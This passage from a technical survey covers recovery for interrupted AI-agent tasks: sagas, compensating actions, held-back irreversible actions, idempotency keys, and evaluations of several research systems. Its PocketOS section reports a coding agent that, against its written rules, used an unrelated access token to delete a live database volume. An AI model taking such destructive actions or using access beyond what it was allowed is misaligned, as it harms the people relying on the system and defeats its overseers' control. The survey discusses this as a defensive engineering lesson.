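Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use "transaction" for smaller units. Their system, ACID-Agent, analyses data files in cycles of exploring the data, writing and running code, and checking the result. If the check fails, the system discards the attempt and tries again, up to twice. It also keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory, so they can't mislead it later. If the check passes, the result joins an append-only workspace, where new versions never overwrite old ones.

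ACID-Agent checks the work by looking for errors, asking a model to review it, and using a small second model to estimate whether the evidence supports the code. If the code looks no more probable with the evidence than without it, the agent probably ignored the evidence and should try again. A database applies its commit rule with certainty, but this check relies on judgement and can accept a wrong analysis or reject a right one. Sun and colleagues call the property "semantic atomicity", and much of their testing measures the quality of answers.

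On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0% when both used the same Qwen model. The difference is 10.6 percentage points, which Sun and colleagues report as a 10.6% improvement. With GLM-5.2, the gap was only 3.2 points. The gains required more than twice as many coding steps.

A test on one group of tasks bears more directly on partial states, because the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed attempts change the workspace and memory. This suggests that half-finished work harms the agent that returns to it, as well as other people. The researchers did not test what happens if someone kills the agent mid-cycle.

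In ACID-Agent, each cycle's additions to the workspace and the memory are meant to be atomic, but the whole task is not. If someone stops the agent after seven of twelve cycles, the results of those seven remain. They are harmless in a private workspace and would help the agent resume. For actions on outside services, the definition requires the system to roll back or compensate for whatever it can. Sun and colleagues propose doing this through tools with logs, idempotency keys and automatic compensation. Their experiments involve only data analysis, though, and don't show how well such tools would repair a half-booked trip.

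## Undoing finished steps with compensating actions

Database researchers worked out an orderly way to undo finished steps in the 1980s. To stop long transactions from delaying the shorter, more common ones, *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, each of which commits separately and releases its locks. In this arrangement, called a saga, each short transaction also has a compensating action, a new action that offsets its effect, as a refund offsets a charge.

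### Backward and forward recovery

A saga consists of steps T1, T2, …, Tn and compensations C1, C2, …, Cn, where each compensation offsets the step with the same number. If T4 fails, the database removes whatever T4 had changed, because each step is an atomic transaction. The saga then runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order. This procedure, called backward recovery, guarantees that either every step takes effect or each completed step is compensated, provided that every compensation eventually succeeds.

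Forward recovery continues from a save point, a record of how far the saga has got. After a crash, the program reads the save point and carries on with the remaining steps. If it saves before every step and never has to abandon the saga, it needs no compensations. This guarantees that all n steps eventually take effect, but only if each remaining step can succeed. Retrying a hotel booking, for example, doesn't help if the hotel is full. A saga can also combine the two methods by compensating back to the last save point and trying another way from there.

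The saga as a whole isn't atomic. Other people and programs can see the effect of T1 as soon as it commits, which may be hours before the saga ends or starts undoing its steps.

### Why a compensation is not an erasure

When a database rolls back a transaction, other users normally never see the abandoned changes. A compensation runs after the changes are already visible, so it can't hide them. The traveller's card statement shows a hotel charge of 300 euros followed by a refund of 260, and the hotel's records show a booking and a cancellation. *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) describes a compensation as reversing a step only "to the extent possible".

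Undoing a step by restoring the old data would often do damage, because it would erase changes made since. Suppose a hotel has eight free rooms. An agent books one and then another customer books one, leaving six. If the hotel cancelled the agent's booking by resetting the number to eight, it would lose track of the other customer's room and might sell it twice. The correct compensation adds one to the current number, which gives seven. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, warns against restoring the original state for this reason.

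Other people may also act on a step before the compensation offsets it. Say a department has 1,000 euros left in its travel budget and an agent spends 850 of it on a trip. That afternoon, a colleague asks for a 300-euro ticket to a conference and is refused. In the evening the agent cancels the trip for a 40-euro fee and the budget rises to 960 euros, but the colleague has already missed the conference. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls this problem a dirty read. One of its countermeasures is a semantic lock, which marks data that is still being updated. If the budget had listed the 850 euros as provisional, the person approving tickets might have waited before refusing.

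### What it costs to cancel the trip

Suppose the user calls off the half-booked trip just after the agent books the car. Only the hotel charges for cancelling, and the compensations run in reverse order:

| Action | Refund | Amount the user has still paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 euros | 850 euros |
| Cancel the car | 150 euros | 700 euros |
| Cancel the hotel room | 260 euros | 440 euros |
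| Cancel the flight | 400 euros | 40 euros |

The remaining cost is the hotel's 40-euro cancellation fee. If the user had stopped the agent before it booked the room, undoing the trip would have cost nothing. Booking the car added 150 euros to the bill but didn't make the trip more expensive to cancel, so the amount an agent has spent is a poor guide to how hard its work is to undo.

Reverse order is a sensible default because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent had also bought a seat upgrade, for example, cancelling the flight first might make the upgrade impossible to refund. The flight, the room and the car don't depend on one another, so the order doesn't affect the total unless a fee is about to change. Microsoft notes that compensations can run in a different order, or some of them at the same time. If the hotel's fee will rise to the full price in two minutes, the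 agent should cancel the room first.

Now suppose the user calls off the trip after the agent has emailed all five guests. Cancelling the bookings still costs 40 euros. The agent can compensate for the emails only by sending a second message saying that the trip is off. If two guests have already bought non-refundable train tickets for 60 euros each, the total cost is 160 euros, but the agent's records don't include the 120 euros for the tickets. Undoing the steps in reverse order works well here because the corrections go out first, before more guests buy tickets. The agent also has to log who received the first message. If it stopped after two emails, sending five corrections would tell three people that a trip they had never heard of was cancelled.

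### Interrupting the compensation

A compensation can be interrupted as easily as the task itself. Suppose the harness cancels the car and the room, then crashes. The user has paid 440 euros and has only a 400-euro flight, for a trip that is no longer happening. Rebooking the car and the room would gain nothing, so the only sensible course is to finish the cancellations.

To do this, the restarted harness needs a record of what it has booked and what it has already cancelled. In the cloud system that Microsoft describes, the program stores the matching compensation as each step succeeds. If it crashes in the short gap between the hotel's booking and the log entry, the log will have no compensation for that room. It is safer for the program to log the booking as pending before it calls the hotel, then add a second entry when the reply arrives. After a crash, the recovery program can check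 with the hotel whether each pending booking exists.

If the crash came while the hotel was processing a cancellation, the harness also can't tell whether the cancellation went through and has to send it again. Compensations should therefore be idempotent, meaning that carrying them out twice has the same effect as once. "Cancel reservation 4417" can be idempotent if the hotel confirms that the reservation is already cancelled, but "Pay the customer 260 euros" is not, because repeating it pays out 520.

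Even a careful recovery can fail if the original step takes effect late. arc42's *Saga pattern*, an entry in a guide to software quality, gives the example of a charge that goes through after its refund. Similarly, an agent might stop waiting for a slow hotel booking, find no reservation to cancel and report that nothing is left to undo, and the hotel might then book the room a minute later. The recovery program should therefore check again after a while.

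Some cancellations will keep failing, perhaps because the hotel has changed its website or disputes the refund. arc42 recommends retrying and then alerting an operator if the failure is permanent. A useful alert would state that the room is still booked and give the reservation number, the reason the cancellation failed and the deadline (for example, the hotel keeps 300 euros after six on Friday). If the operator learned only that the rollback had failed, they would have to reconstruct the whole task.

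### Finding the right compensation for an agent

In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the sequence of compensations in advance, but nobody can do that for steps that a model chooses as it goes. *General dynamic recovery for compensating CSP* (2014), which covers formal models of such processes, distinguishes static recovery, which runs a prepared sequence, from dynamic recovery, which builds the sequence while the system is running. The most flexible form of dynamic recovery can also replace or discard compensations during the run. Agents generally need dynamic recovery, although pairs of actions and compensations, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", can still be fixed beforehand.

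Researchers have paid this problem relatively little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system that plans first and books afterwards. The example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. A language model drafts itineraries, and the user revises them and picks one. The system then turns that itinerary into a saga of five bookings: the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. It pairs each booking with a cancellation.

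SagaLLM stores the inputs and results of each booking outside the model's conversation, along with confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and a graph of which bookings depend on which. If a booking fails, the system uses the graph to work out what to cancel, then has the model replan only the affected part. Separate agents check the new plan against the user's constraints. They are given very little text so that they don't overlook any of it.

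The experiments show why the external record is useful. Chang and Geng tested four language models, all now old, on planning problems that included getting friends to a wedding. In one version, a traffic alert arrives at one o'clock. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver leave for the airport just after one, although under the original plan he had been there since 12:40. A model that is this wrong about what has already happened could easily cancel a booking it never made or overlook one it did make.

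SagaLLM's tests show little about whether its compensations work. They are case studies on four scheduling problems, with no real bookings to cancel. Chang and Geng describe the system's consistency as "guaranteed" but don't report how often a compensation succeeded.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the agent's own code unchanged and add a layer that records every tool call. The layer writes a pending entry before each call and updates it afterwards. When a call fails, it goes through three stages:

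- It retries the call if the error looks temporary, waiting between attempts.
- It asks a language model to find another tool that could do the same job.
- If both fail, it rolls back the whole task, starting with the latest step.

The layer then adds a report to the agent's history showing the model which bookings no longer exist. Looking for an alternative before rolling back suits a failed booking better than a user's stop command. A user who presses stop because the trip is cancelled doesn't want the software to look for another car, so a stop button would have to trigger the rollback directly.

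To undo a step, RAC needs a compensating tool and the right inputs for it. For a flight booking, these are the cancellation tool and the confirmation reference from the original booking. The agent's developer can specify the pair, or the tool's maker can name the compensating tool in the tool's description, for which Perera and colleagues propose a label in the Model Context Protocol. If neither does, RAC relies on a language model.

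On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, compared with 82% for a plain agent. A run could also count as a success if the agent declined the task and left no partial changes. In telecom tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both scored about 100%, but RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2%. Declining is a good result for someone worried about half-finished work, but it doesn't test whether the system can undo anything.

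Three further problems contain failures that the agent's instructions don't mention. Each system attempted each problem three times, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Failure | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
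| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last row is the closest to a half-booked trip, because the agent has to cancel two good bookings when the third proves impossible. RAC did best, but it recorded 15 compensations where two cancellations would have been enough, which suggests that the agent kept booking and cancelling. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three attempts at this problem. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations were the cause. But on the permanent breakdown, even the plain agent succeeded every time with GPT-5.4.

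These numbers are very small, and the team that built RAC also designed the three problems. The team had to repair SagaLLM's published code before running the comparison, so SagaLLM's scores partly reflect those repairs. The results for one planning problem also conflict, since one table lists three successes for RAC in three runs and another lists only one. The experiments support keeping a log and running the rollback outside the model, but they don't yet show that the rollback is reliable.

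### Steps with no inverse

Colombo and Pace (2013), in their survey of compensation research, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, point out that reversal is often impossible when a system interacts with the real world. A compensation then has to offer some other remedy, such as an apology or a payment. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, write that correct compensations can range from a plain undo to special-purpose actions that depend on the application. This flexibility means somebody has to decide what counts as adequate for each kind of step.

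When RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is worrying because an email tool with no "unsend" counterpart could be left out of the rollback, and the report might show no problems even though five guests were still preparing to travel. Perera and colleagues argue that no compensation system can help when no compensation exists, and that raising an error each time would disrupt harmless actions such as printing a line of text. That is a fair reason not to raise an error, but a system can still show the user what it didn't undo. Developers could label each tool as harmless, reversible or irreversible, and the rollback report could then list every irreversible action the agent had taken.

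In RAC's published pseudocode, the rollback ends at the first compensation that fails and sends the user an error. In the trip example, a fault on the car firm's website would leave the hotel and flight booked too, although neither depends on the car. A better rollback would cancel the hotel and flight, keep retrying the car cancellation, and ask for help only with the car.

### Wrong inverses

A language model can choose the wrong compensating tool, or give the right tool the wrong reservation number. If a model gets each compensation right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it correctly undoes all the steps of a ten-step task only about 82% of the time. A mistaken compensation can also be worse than none, for example if it cancels another customer's room.

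Specifying the pairs by hand should reduce this risk. Perera and colleagues tried this on seven problems and found no gain in success, but RAC already succeeded in every run on those problems with pairs chosen by the model. They didn't report results with hand-specified pairs for the three-flight problem, where RAC struggled. The main reason to specify pairs by hand is therefore that a developer can test them before anything goes wrong. When a model has to choose the compensating action, the harness can ask it to do so right after the booking and store the answer for the rollback.

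### Changed circumstances

A compensating action that was right at the time of booking may be wrong by the time it runs. The hotel may charge 40 euros for cancelling until Friday and the full 300 after that. The user may also have changed the booking, perhaps by adding a colleague who still needs the room. Before undoing a step, the harness should look up the booking's current state and compare it with the state the agent left it in. If they differ, it should ask the user.

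Undoing a task can also harm people who had no part in it. Suppose an agent orders food for 30 people from a small bakery and cancels the evening before, as the bakery's terms allow. The agent's log shows a cost of zero, but the bakery has already spent 200 euros on ingredients. Software that replans repeatedly can multiply such harm. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM for the permanent breakdown, it went through ten rounds of replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. This was a simulation, so they only used computing time, but real suppliers would have received thousands of orders and cancellations. A harness can guard against this by capping how many times an agent may cancel and rebook within one task.

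### When finishing is safer than undoing

The best response to a partly finished task is often to finish it. Suppose the agent has booked a flight and a hotel room, and the car it planned to rent is no longer available, but another firm has one for 180 euros. Finishing brings the total to 880 euros, while cancelling the trip costs 40 euros for the hotel's fee. Since that 40 euros is lost either way, the user should go ahead if the trip is worth more than 840 euros to them. RAC would get this case right if its model found the second firm. Otherwise, it would cancel everything, because it can't undo only part of a task, even though the user might have preferred to keep the flight and the room and take taxis.

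Finishing can also be the safer choice when no money is at stake. An agent might be interrupted after cancelling a household's old insurance from midnight but before buying the new policy. It can either reinstate the old policy by phone or buy the new one online. At 11 p.m., when the phone lines are closed, it can keep the house insured only by buying the new policy.

Microsoft's guide to sagas builds this choice into the order of the steps. Compensable steps come first, then a pivot, which is the point of no return, and then steps the program can safely repeat until they succeed. On the trip, the bookings are compensable and the first email to a guest is the pivot. If the harness crashes after the second email, it should send the other three instead of cancelling the trip. But the rule is meant for failures. If the user calls off the trip after the second email, the harness should cancel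 the bookings, since the flight is still refundable, and write to the two guests.

Microsoft gives a similar travel example, in which a customer has three flights but no hotel room. It recommends offering a different hotel and letting the customer decide whether to cancel the flights. An agent that stops overnight may have nobody to ask, but the harness can check the deadlines in its log. If a flight is refundable until noon on Friday and it is only Wednesday, the decision can wait until the user wakes up.

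## Holding back irreversible actions until the end

No compensating action can unsend an email, so the best way to avoid announcing a trip that then falls through is to send the announcement last. The agent would write to the five guests only once the flight, the room and the car were certain. Database engineers had a similar rule by the early 1980s.

### Protected and real actions

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions in a transaction into three kinds:

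- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing if the transaction fails.
- Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are ones that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails.
- Real actions are ones that nobody can undo. Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wing.

Gray compares a transaction log, which can undo some actions but not others, to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth. Following the string back undid his journey but not his killing of the Minotaur.

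The system records each real action in a log of deferred operations and performs it only after the transaction commits. Each operation has a number, so if the system crashes partway through the log, it can start again and skip the operations it has already done.

Gray saw that a travel agency needs more than this, because each airline or hotel treats its booking as final. He proposed deferring the real actions and keeping a compensating action for every booking. If all else failed, the compensating action might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

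For an agent, the treatment of an action depends on whether anyone can undo it and whether it can wait:

| | It can wait until the end | It has to happen now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo it | Editing a file: hold the edit, or make it and restore the old version if the task fails | Booking a refundable flight: book it, and cancel if the task fails |
| Nobody can undo it | Emailing a guest: hold the email | Buying a non-refundable ticket before the fare rises: settle everything else first, or ask the user |

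An action can move between rows over time. For example, a flight that is refundable until noon on Friday belongs in the bottom row after that. An action can usually wait if the agent doesn't need its result. Later steps may need a flight's arrival time or confirmation number, but an agent rarely needs anything back from an email that announces a trip.

### Delayed release

On the trip, delayed release works like this:

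1. The agent calls the email tool with a guest's address and a message.
2. Software between the agent and the tool saves the email in a queue on disk instead of sending it.
3. The software returns a provisional acknowledgement, which tells the agent that the email is queued and will go out when the task is complete.
4. The agent finishes the remaining steps.
5. If they all succeed, the software sends the queued emails. If the task fails or the user calls it off, the software discards them.

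If someone stops the agent before the last step, no guest has heard about the trip, so nobody needs a correction. The risky period is also shorter. An agent that takes seven seconds per round trip needs 28 seconds to get from the first of five emails to the last, while a program that sends two emails a second from a queue needs two seconds. A crash during that time could still leave some guests uninformed, but the queue would show which ones.

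The acknowledgement has to make clear that nothing has happened yet. Otherwise the agent may tell the user that the guests know. In May 2026, a user complained to the cloud provider Railway that its agent had reported erasing a storage volume (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed the deletion was only a proposed change, which had been discarded. If the bot was right, the gate worked, but the user still believed that the data was gone.

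Ordinary business software uses a related method called the transactional outbox. In arc42's *Transactional Outbox*, an example order service marks order 4711 as paid and writes a message about the payment to an outbox in the same database transaction. A separate program, the relay, then passes the message to invoicing and shipping. If the service crashes right after the commit, the message stays in the outbox and goes out after the restart. If the transaction fails, the database undoes both the message and the change to the order.

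The outbox makes only the local database change and the message atomic. Other systems catch up later, as morling.dev's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* explains. Richardson points out in *Pattern* that the relay can also send a message twice if it crashes after sending it but before recording that it did. A receiving program can recognise and ignore the repeat, but a guest would get two emails.

An order service can release its message once a single database transaction has committed, but an agent arranging a trip deals with several companies, and no single commit shows that everything is settled.

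### How Atomix decides when to release an action

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, puts a small piece of software called an adapter in front of each tool. The adapter names the resources that a call touches, such as a particular reservation, and assigns the call to an effect class:

- Reversible calls, such as refundable bookings, run at once. The adapter supplies a compensating action, which may carry a fee.
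- Bufferable calls, such as writes to local files, wait until the end.
- Irreversible calls, such as emails and bank transfers, also wait, and the agent receives a provisional acknowledgement.

An optional fourth class covers calls to services that detect repeated requests, such as some payment services. These calls run immediately, without a custom compensating action.

When every call in a transaction has returned or been cancelled, the software coordinating the agents seals the transaction so that nothing can be added to it. If a tool produces another effect after that, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, Atomix could send the emails while the agent was still changing the bookings.

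Sealing isn't enough when several agents share the same bookings. Suppose one agent is moving the group to another hotel while a second prepares emails with the hotel's address. Atomix numbers their work in order and keeps a frontier for each resource. The frontier reaches a number only when all lower-numbered work on that resource has finished. A sealed transaction T can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed,

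where e(T) is the highest number among T's reads and actions. If the hotel change is number 3 and the emails are number 5, the emails wait until the change has either committed or failed. If it commits, Atomix detects that the second agent read an outdated reservation, aborts its transaction and has it try again with the new address. An agent working on an unrelated reservation doesn't have to wait.

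When a transaction commits, Atomix releases the held actions and treats the bookings as final. When it aborts, Atomix discards the held actions, runs the compensations in reverse order and reports whether anything remains to be repaired. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at rates of up to 30%, these reports were correct in all 600 trials at each rate. Atomix doesn't check whether a transaction is valid. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions. The researchers then added their own check, which blocked all 22.

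### What the experiments found

The main recovery test used the retail tasks in τ-bench and GPT-4.1, now an old model. The researchers injected faults into 30% of tool calls. Some calls failed before running, some took effect but lost their reply, and others timed out or ran twice. Compensations could fail too. A task counted as a clean success only if it also left no unwanted effects or duplicates. A separate test used a real email and web-message receiver to count messages sent by transactions that should have sent none.

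| Method | Clean success on 30 retail tasks | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 |
| Saga | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

Atomix was statistically tied on clean success with checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats the steps from there. In a larger run of 114 trials with faults in 10% of calls, Atomix scored 59% and checkpoint replay 54%, also a statistical tie. Two other methods, which the researchers left out of the message test, scored 3% and 7% on the 30 retail tasks.

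The methods differed most clearly when replies were lost, as in the unanswered hotel call. When lost replies were the only fault, at a rate of 10%, Atomix succeeded on 63% of tasks, checkpoint replay on 57% and an unprotected agent on 30%.

Atomix's lead was smaller in other conditions. When faults came in bursts of three, it succeeded on 67% of retail tasks and the unprotected agent on 60%. Real outages often affect several calls in a row, so this may be the more realistic test. In a comparison using only ten different web tasks, with 30% faults, Atomix had a 57% success rate and the method combining a lock, a log and rollback had 48%.

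The message test is more convincing. It covered five reasons for abandoning a transaction: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a veto by a final check, and the agent choosing a different plan from several it was trying at once. Sagas sent the message in every case except the veto, and the compensation ran too late to stop it. Checkpoint replay sent it after failures and timeouts, when it repeated the call. Atomix never sent an abandoned message, and it didn't do this by blocking everything, since every method sent all 500 valid messages. None of the five reasons was a person pressing stop, but a harness could treat that as an abort too.

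Try-confirm-cancel and the method with a lock, a log and rollback also let no messages out, so holding messages back doesn't require Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is easier to set up because it needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the other method.

Holding back irreversible actions depends on correct labels. When the researchers gave the messaging tool the wrong effect class, 300 of 500 invalid messages were sent. In another test, adapters that named too few resources let 66 conflicting changes through in 200 trials, while adapters that named too many let none through. A developer who is unsure should therefore label a tool irreversible and list its resources broadly, even though this causes some unnecessary waiting.

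Atomix also kept agents from overwriting one another's work. With four agents cancelling and changing the same retail orders, unprotected runs averaged about five conflicts each, and Atomix had none in 100 runs. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait even when their orders were unrelated. With 64 agents, a single lock delayed each task by an average of 2.4 seconds. In a test that combined faults, shared orders and irreversible confirmations, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean at the higher fault rate. Three alternatives scored 62% or 63%, another statistical tie, and unprotected agents scored 17%.

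Atomix is still a prototype that runs in a single process. Its developers wrote simplified versions of the competing methods themselves and chose the faults. Atomix also depends on the coordinating software to advance the frontiers correctly. When that software advanced them too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when it never advanced them, all 200 stayed blocked. In small crash tests, Atomix lost the action in all 50 trials when the process was killed after recording the action but before carrying it out. A transactional outbox would have sent the message after the restart.

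Atomix also cannot release two irreversible actions atomically. If it transfers a deposit and the email that should follow keeps failing, it can only stop and record which action went through. To avoid this, the bank and the email service would have to support a commit protocol such as try-confirm-cancel.

### The PocketOS deletion

Atomix controls only the calls that pass through its adapters, and an agent with a command line may find another way to reach a service. A coding agent did this at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

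In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials while doing a routine task in a test environment. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway. To do this, it sent a single deletion request using an access token from an unrelated file, where Crane had stored it for managing web domains. The token turned out to allow every operation, and the request took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live database and its recent backups.

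A stop button would have been almost useless, because someone would have had to recognise the command and react within nine seconds, and stopping the agent after Railway received the request would not have withdrawn it. One call did all the damage, so there was no partial state to repair. Written rules against destructive commands had no effect, and Techzine concludes that prompt instructions are not enforceable controls.

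Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours, but it ran deletions sent directly to its API immediately, and the agent sent its request that way. A Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about a volume that disappeared 11 days before PocketOS's. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion after the PocketOS incident.

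A delay enforced by the service protects against deletions by any agent or script, whichever tool it uses, but only if someone notices in time. If the delay is 48 hours and an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, the data are gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the office opens.

News reports disagree about how much PocketOS lost. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the loss of everything since a three-month-old backup as permanent, and Techzine reported that recent data could not be fully recovered. Both relied on Crane's early account, from when Railway couldn't yet tell him whether recovery was possible. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the recovery appears complete,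 and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The loss was therefore probably temporary, although the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway. In the meantime, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

### When an irreversible step has to come early

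An agent may have to email a hotel to ask whether it has a wheelchair-accessible room before booking one. A provisional acknowledgement isn't enough, because the agent needs the hotel's answer. The developer can treat the question as a small separate task so that the email goes out immediately. This does little harm if the trip is later cancelled, since asking about a room doesn't commit anyone to booking it.

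Committing money early is riskier, but the agent may be able to pay extra for the right to cancel. Suppose the 400-euro refundable flight also comes in a non-refundable version for 340 euros. If the chance that the trip falls through is p, the refundable ticket costs 400 × (1 − p) euros on average, which is less than 340 when p is above 15%. The agent can first reduce p, for example by reserving a room with free cancellation and checking the dates with the user, and then buy the non-refundable ticket.

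For some agents, nearly every step is irreversible. A customer-service agent that held all its replies until the end of the day would be safe to stop, but the replies would come too late to help customers. Each reply has to be a separate task, with any checks done before it goes out.

### The costs of delay and approval

Held actions can go out of date. An email that the agent writes at ten may give the wrong address by the time it goes out at two. Atomix detects only changes that pass through its own adapters, so it would miss the hotel moving the group to another building. The harness can reduce this risk by checking the booking again just before it sends the emails.

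Holding actions back also means the agent finds out about failures late. If the bank declines a queued payment at the end, the agent has already planned everything else around it. It makes sense to start with the action most likely to fail, so the payment should go before the emails. If the agent stops overnight with the emails still queued, the guests may never hear that their trip is fully booked, so the system should alert someone when actions have been in the queue too long.

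Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. Delayed release makes such approvals less tiresome, because the user can review all five emails together at the end, alongside the final bookings. But if the user is asleep, the task waits until morning, and a fare or a free reservation may expire.

Whether an approval is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on whether anyone can undo the action. Suppose each approval takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time and catches 90% of mistakes. If a mistaken email does 20 euros of harm, asking pays off only when more than about 3% of the emails are wrong. If losing a database would cost 50,000 euros, asking pays off even when only about one deletion in 90,000 is a mistake. Asking about every minor action would also make people more likely to approve without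 reading, or to switch on automatic approval, as many experienced Claude Code users do.

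## Retrying an interrupted call without doing it twice

When the half-booked trip stopped during the unanswered hotel call, the harness couldn't tell whether the hotel had booked the room. What it does next determines how many rooms the traveller ends up with:

| What the harness does | The request was lost | The hotel is still processing it | Only the reply was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No room | One room | One room |
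| Sends the request again | One room | Two rooms | Two rooms |
| Looks for a booking and sends again if it finds none | One room | Two rooms | One room |
| Sends the request again with the same idempotency key | One room | One room | One room |

Not retrying an interrupted call gives at-most-once effects, meaning the action happens once or not at all. Repeating the request until an answer arrives gives at-least-once effects, where the action happens but may happen several times. The user wants exactly-once effects, such as one booking however many messages it takes. On a network that loses messages, the harness may have to send a request more than once, so the service has to recognise repeats. It can do this if each request carries an idempotency key, a label shared by all requests for the same action.

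### How an idempotency key works

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the method for the payment company's own API. If the hotel worked the same way, the steps would be:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key, usually a long random string, and saves it.
2. The harness sends the booking request together with the key.
3. The hotel sees that the key is new, books the room, and stores its response under the key.
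4. If no response arrives, the harness sends the same request with the same key. The hotel finds the key and returns the stored response without booking again.

If a repeated request arrives while Stripe is still processing the original, Stripe returns a conflict error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells the client to wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment. Stripe rejects a repeat that has the same key but a different amount.

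Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and a retry after that can create a second payment. If a client still doesn't know the outcome by then, Stripe advises looking up the payment instead of retrying with the old key or a new one. An agent stopped on Friday evening and restarted on Monday morning is past this limit.

The stored response may be an error. If Stripe's server fails partway through a request, it returns a 500 error, even though the payment may have gone through. Every repeat then gets the same error, so the client again has to look up the payment. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the newer part of the API recognises repeats for 30 days and tries to complete failed requests without repeating anything that succeeded. This suits interrupted agents much better, but most of Stripe's API still follows the older rules.

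### The draft standard

Services expect the key in different places. PayPal uses its own header name, and Square puts the key in the body of the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a common header. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) was still a working-group draft as of 22 October 2026, due to expire on 25 April 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

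The draft assigns an error code to each misuse: 400 for a missing key, 409 for a repeat that arrives while the original is running, and 422 for a key reused with different content. A service may detect changed content by computing a fingerprint from the whole request or from selected fields. It should publish how long it keeps keys.

The working group hasn't settled what a service should return for a repeated request. In the previous version, Jena and Dalal (2025) wanted the service to return the earlier result, "success or an error", as Stripe's older API does. In the new version, Jena and colleagues ask for a response consistent with the request "being completed according to the user's intent", which would allow a service to finish failed work. They list this wording as still open for discussion.

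They also warn that a client can't assume a service will respect a key. A service that ignores unfamiliar headers would accept both requests and book two rooms, so a harness needs to know which services support keys before it retries a call.

### The LIMBO sandbox

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) asked whether the model, the harness or the service determines how often agents repeat an action by mistake. Li built LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services for social posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out tasks such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team. A hidden ledger records every effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

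LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault:

- Four timeouts look identical to the agent. The service never runs the request, runs it but loses the response, runs it 90 seconds after it was sent, or runs it after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours.
- Two server errors also look identical, but one comes before the action takes effect and the other after.
- A batch of changes times out when half of it is done.
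- The network delivers a successful request twice, without any error.
- Four errors are unambiguous: a brief outage, a lasting outage, a rate limit and a renamed field.

The study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers, run in one minimal harness and three production ones. When a request timed out, the agents couldn't tell whether it had taken effect. In pairs of episodes that differed only in this respect, the agent's next action was the same 87% of the time, about as often as in two runs of the same episode.

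### Why checking first is not enough

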